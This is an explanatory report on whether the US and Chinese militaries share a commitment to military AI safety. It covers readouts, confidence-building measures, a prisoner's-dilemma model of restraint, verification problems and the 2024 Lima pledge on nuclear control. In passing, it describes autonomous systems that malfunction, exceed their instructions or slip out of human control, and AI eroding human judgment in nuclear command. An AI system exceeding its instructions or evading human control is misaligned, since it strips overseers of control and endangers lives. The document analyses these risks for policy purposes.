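# Do the US and Chinese militaries share a commitment to AI safety? The evidence and the experts' doubts

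## What it would mean for two militaries to share a commitment

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI) for military use. Both governments say that humans must stay in control of military AI, and both are building more of it. Officials and scholars in both countries also speak of a common interest in AI safety, which here means preventing serious harm from AI through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Many experts on AI policy and ethics doubt that the two governments, especially their armed forces, will act on that interest. It is easy to mistake an interest or a statement for a commitment, so judging whether the two militaries share a commitment requires using these words carefully.

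### Interests, statements and commitments

Two countries can share an interest without ever discussing it. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ask in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) what happens when an autonomous drone ship from one country collides with one from another. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from a battle that began with a software fault, so they share an interest in avoiding one.

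A shared statement exists when both governments express the same view. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two men expressed much the same view, but neither promised any specific action on any weapon.

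A commitment is a stated promise that others can hold a government or military to. For example, the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set up notification procedures and information exchanges to keep each navy from misreading the other's ships and movements. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, judges that it lowered the risk of accidental conflict, but only mildly. Countries can also break commitments. Stokes and Remler cite the 2015 US-Chinese cybersecurity deal as one that Beijing kept poorly.

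The naval agreement is a model confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes rivals' conduct easier to interpret without limiting their weapons. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, borrows a list of the four most common kinds from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, agreeing on "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting military readiness and operations. All four depend on the fact that even enemies want to avoid an accidental war. Horowitz suggests a similar agreement for autonomous systems, under which each side would give the other some information about the systems it deploys.

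### How military AI could cause harm that neither side wants

Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a human commander, who still gives the order. The danger is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine with a judgment that the person was better placed to make. Horowitz gives the example of Patriot missile crews in 2003, who wrongly trusted a system for distinguishing friend from foe and fired on their own side. He also cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those participants did worse than the ones without it, because they missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully valid indicators contradicted it.

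An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A fault in such a weapon might sink a ship or bring down an aircraft during a routine encounter. The government responsible would have to persuade its rival that nobody had ordered the attack, which is hard when software controls the weapon. Some evidence is reassuring. Lawfare notes that the reported use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine does not appear to have provoked more retaliation than remotely piloted drones do. But those weapons entered a war already under way, so their use there is little evidence of what would follow a first shot between two countries at peace.

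In cyber operations, there may be even less time for explanation. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai describes how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, adds that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The affected country would struggle to tell any of these from a deliberate strike. The Straits Times reports that the two experts fear leaders could have minutes to decide if the target were a nuclear command network.

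The gravest use of AI is in nuclear command, control and communications: the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a country detects a nuclear attack and orders the release of its own weapons. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely showed an incoming American attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. That system did not use machine learning, but a modern one might, and its designers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real ones. Horowitz thinks the next false alarm could go worse because a military that trusted the algorithm might post fewer watch officers, or because the officer on duty might defer to it. AI can also affect nuclear decisions from outside these systems. If it speeds up conventional war, a government that fears defeat within hours may put its missiles on hair-trigger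 alert or give local commanders advance authority to launch.

Horowitz also makes the opposite case, that militaries have their own reasons to keep unreliable software away from nuclear weapons, because they want their systems to work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. AI could even give a leader more time to think by detecting a real launch or exposing a false alarm sooner. He concludes that there is too little evidence to settle the matter, since militaries have barely begun to integrate modern AI into nuclear systems.

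Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, describes how any of these faults could become a crisis. A technical failure or a government's decision leads an AI-enabled platform to act, the action kills people or destroys something, and the injured country responds. If the response also relies on AI, it could fail too, and the conflict can escalate. Sisson concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of such a crisis. The case for a shared interest therefore rests on plausible scenarios and a handful of precedents, several of which predate the technology.

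Both governments name human control as the remedy, meaning that a person, not a machine, decides on the use of force. They have not published a common definition, and the phrase covers very different arrangements. Specialists speak of a human "in the loop" when the system waits for a person's approval, "on the loop" when a person supervises and can step in, and "out of the loop" when the system acts alone. In a reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing would let some surveillance and logistics systems run by themselves but keep a human in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. He also warns that the human in many such systems gives only formal approval and has little real opportunity to intervene. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on a definition because, without one, each could use the same words to justify a different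 degree of autonomy.

### Who speaks for whom

In the United States, the president commands the armed forces. The Department of War, as the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, writes their rules and buys their weapons. The State Department conducts diplomacy, and the White House's National Security Council coordinates policy among the departments. The Straits Times notes that the US government has no single arms-control office for AI.

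In 2026 the Treasury, which commands no troops, has done much of the public talking about AI and China. Treasury Secretary Bessent presented the government dialogue with China on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also announced on television that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions.

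Responsibility for AI diplomacy is clearer in Beijing, where the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control formally handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. But the ministry does not command the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. Asia Society describes the commission as the country's top military command centre and notes that a second commission technically exists within the state.

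The party's authority over the army has practical effects. When Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, tried to mobilise troops for rescue work, the PLA did not move until the next day, when the commission ordered it to, according to South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party and the military*. The defence minister, whom foreign visitors might take for the counterpart of the American defence secretary, is also outside the direct chain of command for combat operations. His ministry mainly manages the armed forces' relations with outsiders (Defense One, 2024). The commission has its own body for dealing with foreign militaries, the Office of International Military Cooperation. *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy* (Sbragia and Allen, 2022) traces the office's history.

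A diplomat's promise may therefore never reach the people who operate the weapons. A president's promise is more likely to, since both Trump and Xi can give orders to their forces, but it still has to be turned into orders, training and technical requirements before it changes what a missile crew or a programmer does. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Eighteen months later, Stokes and Remler of CNAS were still proposing that working-level experts meet to settle what carrying out that commitment would involve. A president's successors also may not feel bound by the promise.

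On the Chinese side, much depends on Xi Jinping. Purges had left the Central Military Commission with only two members by October 2026, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who also helps oversee discipline in the armed forces, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). That may make it easier for Xi to impose a decision, but it also leaves very few top officers to work out the details with the Americans.

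Track 1 talks are between governments, while Track 2 talks are between non-official experts, who can try out ideas that officials are not ready to voice but cannot commit a military to them. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held Track 2 meetings on AI and national security since October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says the participants worked discreetly, partly to give the two governments the confidence to deal with each other directly. Biden and Xi endorsed a Track 1 dialogue in November 2023, and Trump and Xi agreed to launch one in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

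### Four questions for every case

One test of a shared commitment is whether both sides state it in their own texts. After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the two often differ. If a point appears in only one readout, the reader has only one government's account of what the other accepted. The Shenzhen understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

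*Is it specific?* Bessent said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major. In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, proposes a pledge specific enough for an officer to know whether he had kept it. Both countries would require a human to authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters between their forces, such as air intercepts or the shadowing of ships.

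*Does it bind the armed forces?* Good evidence would be an order, directive or testing requirement that applies the promise to the relevant units. A military can also adopt such a rule without promising its rival anything. That may do more for safety than a joint statement at a summit, but it is not a shared commitment unless the other side adopts a similar rule.

AI makes it unusually difficult for one side to verify that the other is keeping an agreement. Kahl points out that the same software can run on civilian and military networks, and that a drone with AI on board looks much like a drone without it. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might learn how to defeat or copy the system. Promises about procedure are easier to check than promises about software, because a navy knows whether a notification arrived and a caller knows whether anyone answered the phone.

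An understanding that fails some of these tests can still be worth having. Stokes and Remler argue that exchanging views can by itself help each side tell an accident from an intended attack. That improves safety, but less than a rule that both militaries have adopted and each can see the other following. The evidence comes from seven cases, some of them single events and others still in progress.

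| Case | Dates |
|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons | November 2024 |
| International talks on autonomous weapons and military AI | US-led declaration in February 2023; UN discussions continuing in June 2026 |
| Government AI dialogue | Endorsed in November 2023; agreed again in May 2026; Shenzhen meeting on November 19, 2026 |
| Military hotlines and the AI incident channel | Unanswered US calls in February 2023; AI channel agreed in September 2026 |
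| Conduct of the US military | Continuing in 2026 |
| Conduct of the Chinese military | Continuing in 2026 |
| Unofficial expert talks | Since October 2019 |

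## Why experts doubt that shared interests will be acted on

Before the first US-Chinese government talks on AI in 2024, specialists who followed them closely thought both countries wanted to avoid unintended consequences. The specialists were less sure that the two militaries had common goals. Magnier reports in *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* that each government worried that limiting its own forces would help the other.

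Experts who have negotiated with Beijing tend to be more pessimistic about productive talks than those who have not. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel polled two groups of experts on twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. One group had taken part in official US-China talks under Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other belonged to unofficial talks on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every topic. The poll doesn't show which group is right. The former officials have seen more talks collapse, but few of those talks were about AI.

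### The fear of falling behind

The most common reason for doubt is that a country that holds back may lose ground to one that does not. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Hass and Chan discuss the danger that both militaries will rush AI into operations and neglect safety precautions and human oversight. Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, thinks neither side is likely to accept binding limits that could put it at a disadvantage. In Tsinghua CISS's 2026 collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University similarly fears that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He argues that each new deployment by one country prompts the other to spend as much or more, and that neither is willing to look weak.

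The pressure to act quickly makes the problem worse for armed forces, because an officer who waits for a human check may lose to an opponent who skips it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He expects AI to keep making lethal mistakes until one is catastrophic enough to make everyone reconsider.

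Many in Washington also believe that the race will have a single winner. In the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, explained that policymakers who hold this view think the United States must speed up. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News after the September summit that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes ambitious joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

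The prisoner's dilemma, a simple game, shows how two countries can share an interest and still fail to act on it. Suppose each must choose between restraint and racing to field risky military AI. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to the country making the choice.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 4 | 1 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. In a single round, both countries therefore race and score 1 each, even though both can see that mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

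Restraint becomes possible if the game repeats, because a country that cheats today can lose the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. Let T = 4 be the payoff for racing alone, R = 3 the payoff for mutual restraint and P = 1 the payoff for mutual racing. Let d be the weight a country gives to the next round compared with this one, and q the chance that its rival detects a breach in the round when it happens. Suppose also that a detected breach ends cooperation for good. A cheat gains T − R immediately. If caught, it loses R − P in every later round, a loss worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint therefore holds when q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) is at least T − R, which means:

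q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / [d(R − P)]

If d is 0.9, a detection chance of about 6% is enough to sustain restraint. If d is 0.5, the chance must be at least 50%. If d is below a third, restraint fails even when detection is certain.

So patient rivals do not need to catch every breach, but the chance of detection they need rises with the size of the prize. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the patient countries would need a 39% chance of detection, and the less patient ones could not sustain restraint at all. Believing that the race will have a single winner makes the prize look larger, and so makes restraint harder to sustain. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races and care more about spreading AI through their economy. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, doubts that China has chosen to trail at the frontier,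 citing Chinese developers' complaints that they lack computing power. Both men were talking mainly about the most advanced general AI, so we can't infer much from their views about how large a prize the PLA sees in autonomous weapons.

The model treats each country as one player with one plan, but presidents leave office and armed forces have their own interests. It gives both countries the same payoffs, although one may be ahead. It also assumes that nobody raises a false alarm. If false alarms had a 5% chance of ending cooperation in each round, patient countries would need a detection chance of about 13% instead of about 6%. War is a bigger problem, because a government fighting for survival may care very little about the next round. A promise of restraint is therefore weakest in wartime, when the weapons are most likely to be used, and rules for peacetime encounters have better prospects.

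The political scientist Robert Jervis used the same game in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to ask what makes cooperation easier. The security dilemma is that the steps one country takes to protect itself often make others less safe, so they respond in kind even if nobody wants a war. Jervis argued that countries are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual restraint, gain less from cheating, and lose less from being cheated. The dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and countries cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

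Military AI has both problems to some degree. Software that finds mobile missile launchers, for example, could help a country defend itself or prepare a first strike. Qi warns that better reconnaissance could tempt the stronger side to try to destroy the other's nuclear forces, and could push the weaker side to use its weapons before it loses them. Yet he thinks the trouble goes beyond Jervis's security dilemma, which can trap two countries that only want to keep what they have. He believes the United States and China each hope to use AI to shift the balance in their favour, an ambition that reassurance would do little to remove.

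The payoffs above do not apply to every safety measure, however. A navy that tests its drones until they stop mistaking fishing boats for warships ends up with better drones, whether or not its rival does the same. As Horowitz argued about nuclear systems, militaries have their own reasons to avoid unreliable software. A military that fears falling behind therefore has a strong reason not to give up a useful capability, but much less reason to resist making it work properly.

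### Software is hard to inspect

Cold War arms control relied on counting weapons. Satellites could photograph missile silos, bombers and submarines, and later treaties let inspectors visit bases to check the numbers. A government could not easily build or hide hundreds of missiles in a short time.

Software is easy to copy, and satellites can't detect it. An inspector who has examined a drone's code knows little about the drone once that code is updated. In some weapons, operators might be able to switch off the requirement for human approval at the start of a war. Even an honest government may struggle to show what its own system will do. Singer (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that civilian models change after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities, and that both countries' tests for dangerous behaviour are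 immature and mostly lack common standards.

Kahl pointed out that closer inspection could teach the inspectors how to defeat the system. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly considers nuclear forces too sensitive for much mutual transparency soon. Kimmel doubts that Beijing will offer the openness that arms control requires. He thinks China is trying to reach nuclear parity before it negotiates, and he expects it to do the same with AI.

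Some advocates want to monitor computing power instead. Kimmel cites a proposal called Plan A, under which countries would declare their computing resources and pause AI training by 2029. Such declarations could cover the big data centres that train the most advanced models, but they would reveal much less about a drone that runs its software on a small onboard computer. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding their presidents reached in Shenzhen will work, so they have not dealt with any of these problems.

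The best reply is that governments can learn something useful without inspecting code. Qi suggests that they might one day share some testing practices and limited information about the safety of their algorithms. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says that American officials cannot take their Chinese counterparts' word that they test for a risk, but that a serious discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about it. Sheehan admits that this is weak evidence of what a military will do. It may be enough for an exchange of safety practices, but it is hardly enough for an agreement to give up a weapon.

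### Principles vague enough to permit anything

Because verification is so difficult, governments tend to agree on principles instead, and vague principles are easy to keep. Jiang worries that both countries could use the phrase "human control" to defend different degrees of autonomy, and the problem of ambiguous wording extends well beyond that phrase. Kimmel observes that when Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he could have meant protecting users, or protecting China's own technology and national security from foreigners.

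Qi points to a deeper problem. AI enters nuclear and other strategic decisions at many points, from gathering intelligence and sorting warnings to advising leaders. A promise to leave the final decision to a person does not cover most of these uses. Liao raised a related concern about conventional war, telling VOA that unless militaries define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

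In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for real human control. The system must respond to the relevant facts around it and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects. An exhausted officer who approves hundreds of targets without understanding how the software chose them would probably fail that test, even though a human approved each one. It is unclear whether either military would accept such a demanding definition of human control.

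Defenders of broad principles see them as a first step. In Axios's *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*, Sheehan suggested in 2024 that the two countries pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control, calling this "not a huge sacrifice" but meaningful as a symbol. The presidents made that pledge later that year. Sun wants the two governments to build on it by breaking nuclear operations and conflict scenarios into steps and assessing the risk AI creates at each one. This is a sensible way to turn a principle into rules, but it is still only a proposal.

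### When safety depends on chips, or on Taiwan

The American export controls that keep advanced computer chips out of China are the issue most likely to make an otherwise acceptable AI safety deal impossible to sign. After the first official talks, Geopolitechs described most Chinese experts as more concerned with these controls and China's right to develop AI. Singer says the talks failed partly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted.

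American experts disagree about what to do with the controls. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* sets out three positions:

- Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, believes that China treats the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions. He would tighten the controls so that the United States could develop its own safety rules from a position of strength and then press China to adopt them.
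- Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA Group, thinks a strategy that openly presents Chinese progress as illicit would make technical talks harder.
- Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. He argues that they have not stopped China from building powerful AI anyway.

Sheehan and Singer reject trading chips for AI safety. Sheehan's reason is that safety takes sustained effort, and a government that offers it as a grudging concession is unlikely to do it well. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also keep export controls out of the talks and discuss only technical risks. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks that already handle them.

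That separation suits Washington better than Beijing, since it leaves the controls in place. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Yet Trump and Xi reached their Shenzhen understanding while Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies, as Udinmwen reported. New restrictions evidently do not rule out every agreement, but they may still rule out one that requires large concessions, and this one has so far required little of either side.

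Disputes unrelated to technology can do as much damage. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks between the two militaries, along with talks on law enforcement and climate change. Kimmel also lists earlier breakdowns after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet. Military talks are easy to suspend in protest, so a safety arrangement that depends on them could collapse during the crisis it was meant to contain, especially if nobody answers the hotline.

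### Mistrust on both sides

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Many Americans suspect Beijing of using talks to gain time. The hawks Kimmel describes think drawn-out negotiations often suit China because they delay change. Kimmel acknowledges that both governments may want to talk without doing anything. Talks help fill out a summit document and make a country look responsible.

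Chinese experts have their own reasons for suspicion. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, observes that Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's progress in AI as a strategic threat and adding sanctions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is willing to exchange safety methods on equal terms but would refuse rules written by the United States alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also worries that security could become an excuse for restricting civilian AI and scientific exchange. In 2024 Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that he did not expect American hardliners to change their attitude (*China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*). His remarks fit the government's line. Xiao is harder to dismiss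 because she also criticises Beijing for calling for substantive talks without publishing its own agenda.

Suspicion can also defeat a sincere attempt at reassurance. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which American participants tried to show restraint by moving an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Chinese team thought the carrier had moved to a safer position from which to attack. A military that announced it was keeping some AI system out of its forces could meet the same reaction, and its rival would find software much harder to locate than a carrier.

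Washington's written assurances have a similar problem. The same article notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy disclaims any wish to dominate China but also calls for a strong military defence along the island chain off its coast. Ashford (2021), in *Reality Check #1*, warns that when intentions are uncertain, a build-up meant to deter can start an arms race. She considers Chinese intentions largely unknown, which does not justify assuming either the worst or the best.

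The philosopher Stephen Cave and his colleague Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder, even if no real race was under way. Xiao has a similar complaint about Washington today. This is a fair criticism of political speeches, but changing them would not end the competition between the two militaries.

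Supporters of dialogue reply that it never depended on trust. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of its unofficial talks with Tsinghua to mutual interest. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* finds some support for this in official talks. It concludes that Washington and Beijing can sustain discussions of shared risks when they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and each see some value in taking part. But mutual interest can sustain unofficial talks more easily than military ones, because unofficial talks commit nobody to anything.

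### What the two countries could do without trust

Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", is meant to avoid most of these objections. Each country would make its AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would share warnings about new threats and some testing methods, and each would learn more about the other's precautions. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now and would treat any that emerged as a bonus.

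The game described above does not apply to such precautions or to the navy's better-tested drones. Deciding whether to share a method is harder, because techniques for testing a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. Sheehan favours sharing methods that improve safety far more than capability. For example, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to have a method that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

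There are signs that Chinese researchers take the risks seriously. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. This makes technical talks more promising than they were in 2024. But neither Shanghai AI Lab nor Anthropic controls military forces, and Sheehan's proposal is mostly about advanced AI in general. Parallel action also leaves a risk of misunderstanding at sea and in the air, because two navies could each test their drones carefully and still misread each other when the drones met.

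Confidence-building measures are better suited than arms control to governments that fear falling behind. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the planned AI dialogue and incident channel should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than expected to deliver arms control. Neither would slow innovation, change the balance of power, or include any means of enforcement. Her argument answers the fear of falling behind quite well, since a government gives up little by explaining an accident, but it does not show that the government will explain honestly or in time.

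Chan also expects only limited cooperation. He believes the two countries can reduce some risks without broad trust by agreeing on non-binding safety guidelines, sharing limited information about the misuse of AI and setting up emergency contacts. Much of this is aimed at terrorists and criminals, whom neither government wants to help. On military AI, he expects Xi to seek an official dialogue at most. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, he told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

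Small steps have some historical support. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes that adversaries have agreed on rules for military encounters during earlier periods of tension and innovation. The best-known example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of each other's formations and could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two governments also agreed to warn of dangerous exercises in advance, exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés and review the agreement every year.

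The agreement limited no weapons, and it had several advantages that an agreement on software would lack. A captain could see a breach as it happened (high q), neither navy gained much from cheating (low T), and both knew that their ships would meet again (high d). It also put naval officers in direct contact with each other, so it reached the people whose behaviour it was meant to change. But it did not prevent every clash. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right of passage. Horowitz's lukewarm verdict therefore seems about right. His suggested version for autonomous systems could still be useful, because the other side can see how close a drone comes to a ship without reading its code.

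The second precedent involves China directly and is less encouraging. In September 2015 Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets that would help its companies compete. Chinese military hackers were part of the problem, and in 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five PLA officers with breaking into American companies.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that the break-ins it attributed to groups based in China had dropped from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in 2014, before the pledge, so the pledge cannot explain all of it. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and pressure from Washington, which had considered sanctions before the summit. Still, outsiders could measure this change in conduct,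 and few promises about AI have produced anything like it.

By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what it allowed, and the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers, this time linking them to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Beijing denied the accusations. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, and blames its wording in part. The pledge banned theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. Investigators could show that a hacker had entered a company's network, but proving what his government meant to do with the files was much harder.

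## Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi pledged that a person must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. This pledge is simpler than the 2015 pledge on hacking. It is the best evidence that the two countries share a commitment to AI safety, because both governments published it in nearly the same words and it concerns their most destructive weapons.

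### From doubt to agreement

A year earlier, specialists had expected little. Before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, anonymous sources told the South China Morning Post that the two would promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons. They agreed instead to hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, and Asia Times wrote that their statements gave no clear sign that a joint declaration was near. Oriana Skylar Mastro of Stanford University wanted a promise not to automate nuclear command to be among the first agreements, but she doubted that the presidents would agree to arms control talks on AI and nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense, an American trade publication, also noted that US law prevented the president from accepting a ban without congressional approval.

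In *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring*, Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University in the Netherlands told Lau that she was "not optimistic" about joint rules. She thought Washington wanted to limit China's technology, while Beijing wanted to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

The doubters seemed to be right for most of 2024. In September a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text saying that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. China declined to sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi accepted much the same idea from Biden, after what GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) calls "months of reported resistance".

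Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made this statement before. Asked how Beijing's position had changed since Seoul, he said he could not speak for China (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*). Beijing may have found it easier to agree on one sentence with an equal than to endorse a long document that Washington was promoting. The sceptics were still partly right, because the presidents signed no treaty and Congress approved nothing.

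### The wording in Washington and Beijing

The White House (2024) published one readout of the meeting, and Beijing published two. The main one was *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About three and a half hours later, Beijing published a fuller account by a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

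| Subject | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | The leaders "affirmed the need" | The presidents "stressed the need" | The presidents "affirmed the need" |
| Risks of AI | "address the risks" and "improve AI safety" | No mention | "deal with risks" and "make AI safer" |
| Military AI in general | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No mention | Adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

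All three texts contain the phrase "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The change of verb hardly matters, since "stressed" is if anything the stronger word. The omissions matter more, because the main Chinese readout does not mention that the presidents discussed caution in military AI. The spokesperson added the missing material the same day and listed the whole passage among the "common understandings" of the meeting. Few statements about military AI appear so clearly in both governments' texts.

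The sentence is less firm than it first appears. The presidents affirmed a need for human control, which is weaker than promising to maintain it. They did not mention AI in the sentence, but it appears in a passage about AI, so the meaning is plain. They also left "human control" undefined, and researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) find that governments still have no shared understanding of the term. Even so, some nuclear powers have not gone this far. SIPRI (2025) counts just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states as having explicitly said that they intend to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use.

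### From sensor to launch

A decision to use nuclear weapons is one step in a process that could take less than half an hour, roughly the time a long-range missile needs to fly between China and the United States. Satellites and radars detect a launch. A warning centre judges whether the signal is a missile and alerts commanders, who assess the size of the attack and where it is heading. Staff officers give the leader options. If the leader chooses a nuclear response, the order goes to crews, who check that it is genuine and launch the weapons.

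| Step | What AI might do | Does the Lima pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pick out a missile's heat or radar signal | No |
| Warning | Classify the signal as an attack and raise the alarm | No |
| Assessment | Estimate the attack's size, target and purpose | No |
| Options | Draft or rank possible responses | No |
| Order | Decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Launch | Relay and check the order, then fire | Unclear |

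Read literally, the pledge does not restrict AI in the first four steps, so a repeat of the 1983 false alarm could comply with it. Software might mistake sunlight on clouds for missiles, as the Soviet system did, and a second program might rank the possible responses. A president with a few minutes left might then choose the first one on the list. This would satisfy the pledge because a human made the decision, even though nearly everything the president knew came from software.

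The launch step is harder to classify. Once a leader has decided to launch, a machine could relay the order and fire the missiles without taking the decision away from anyone, but automating this step would remove the crews who might notice that something was wrong.

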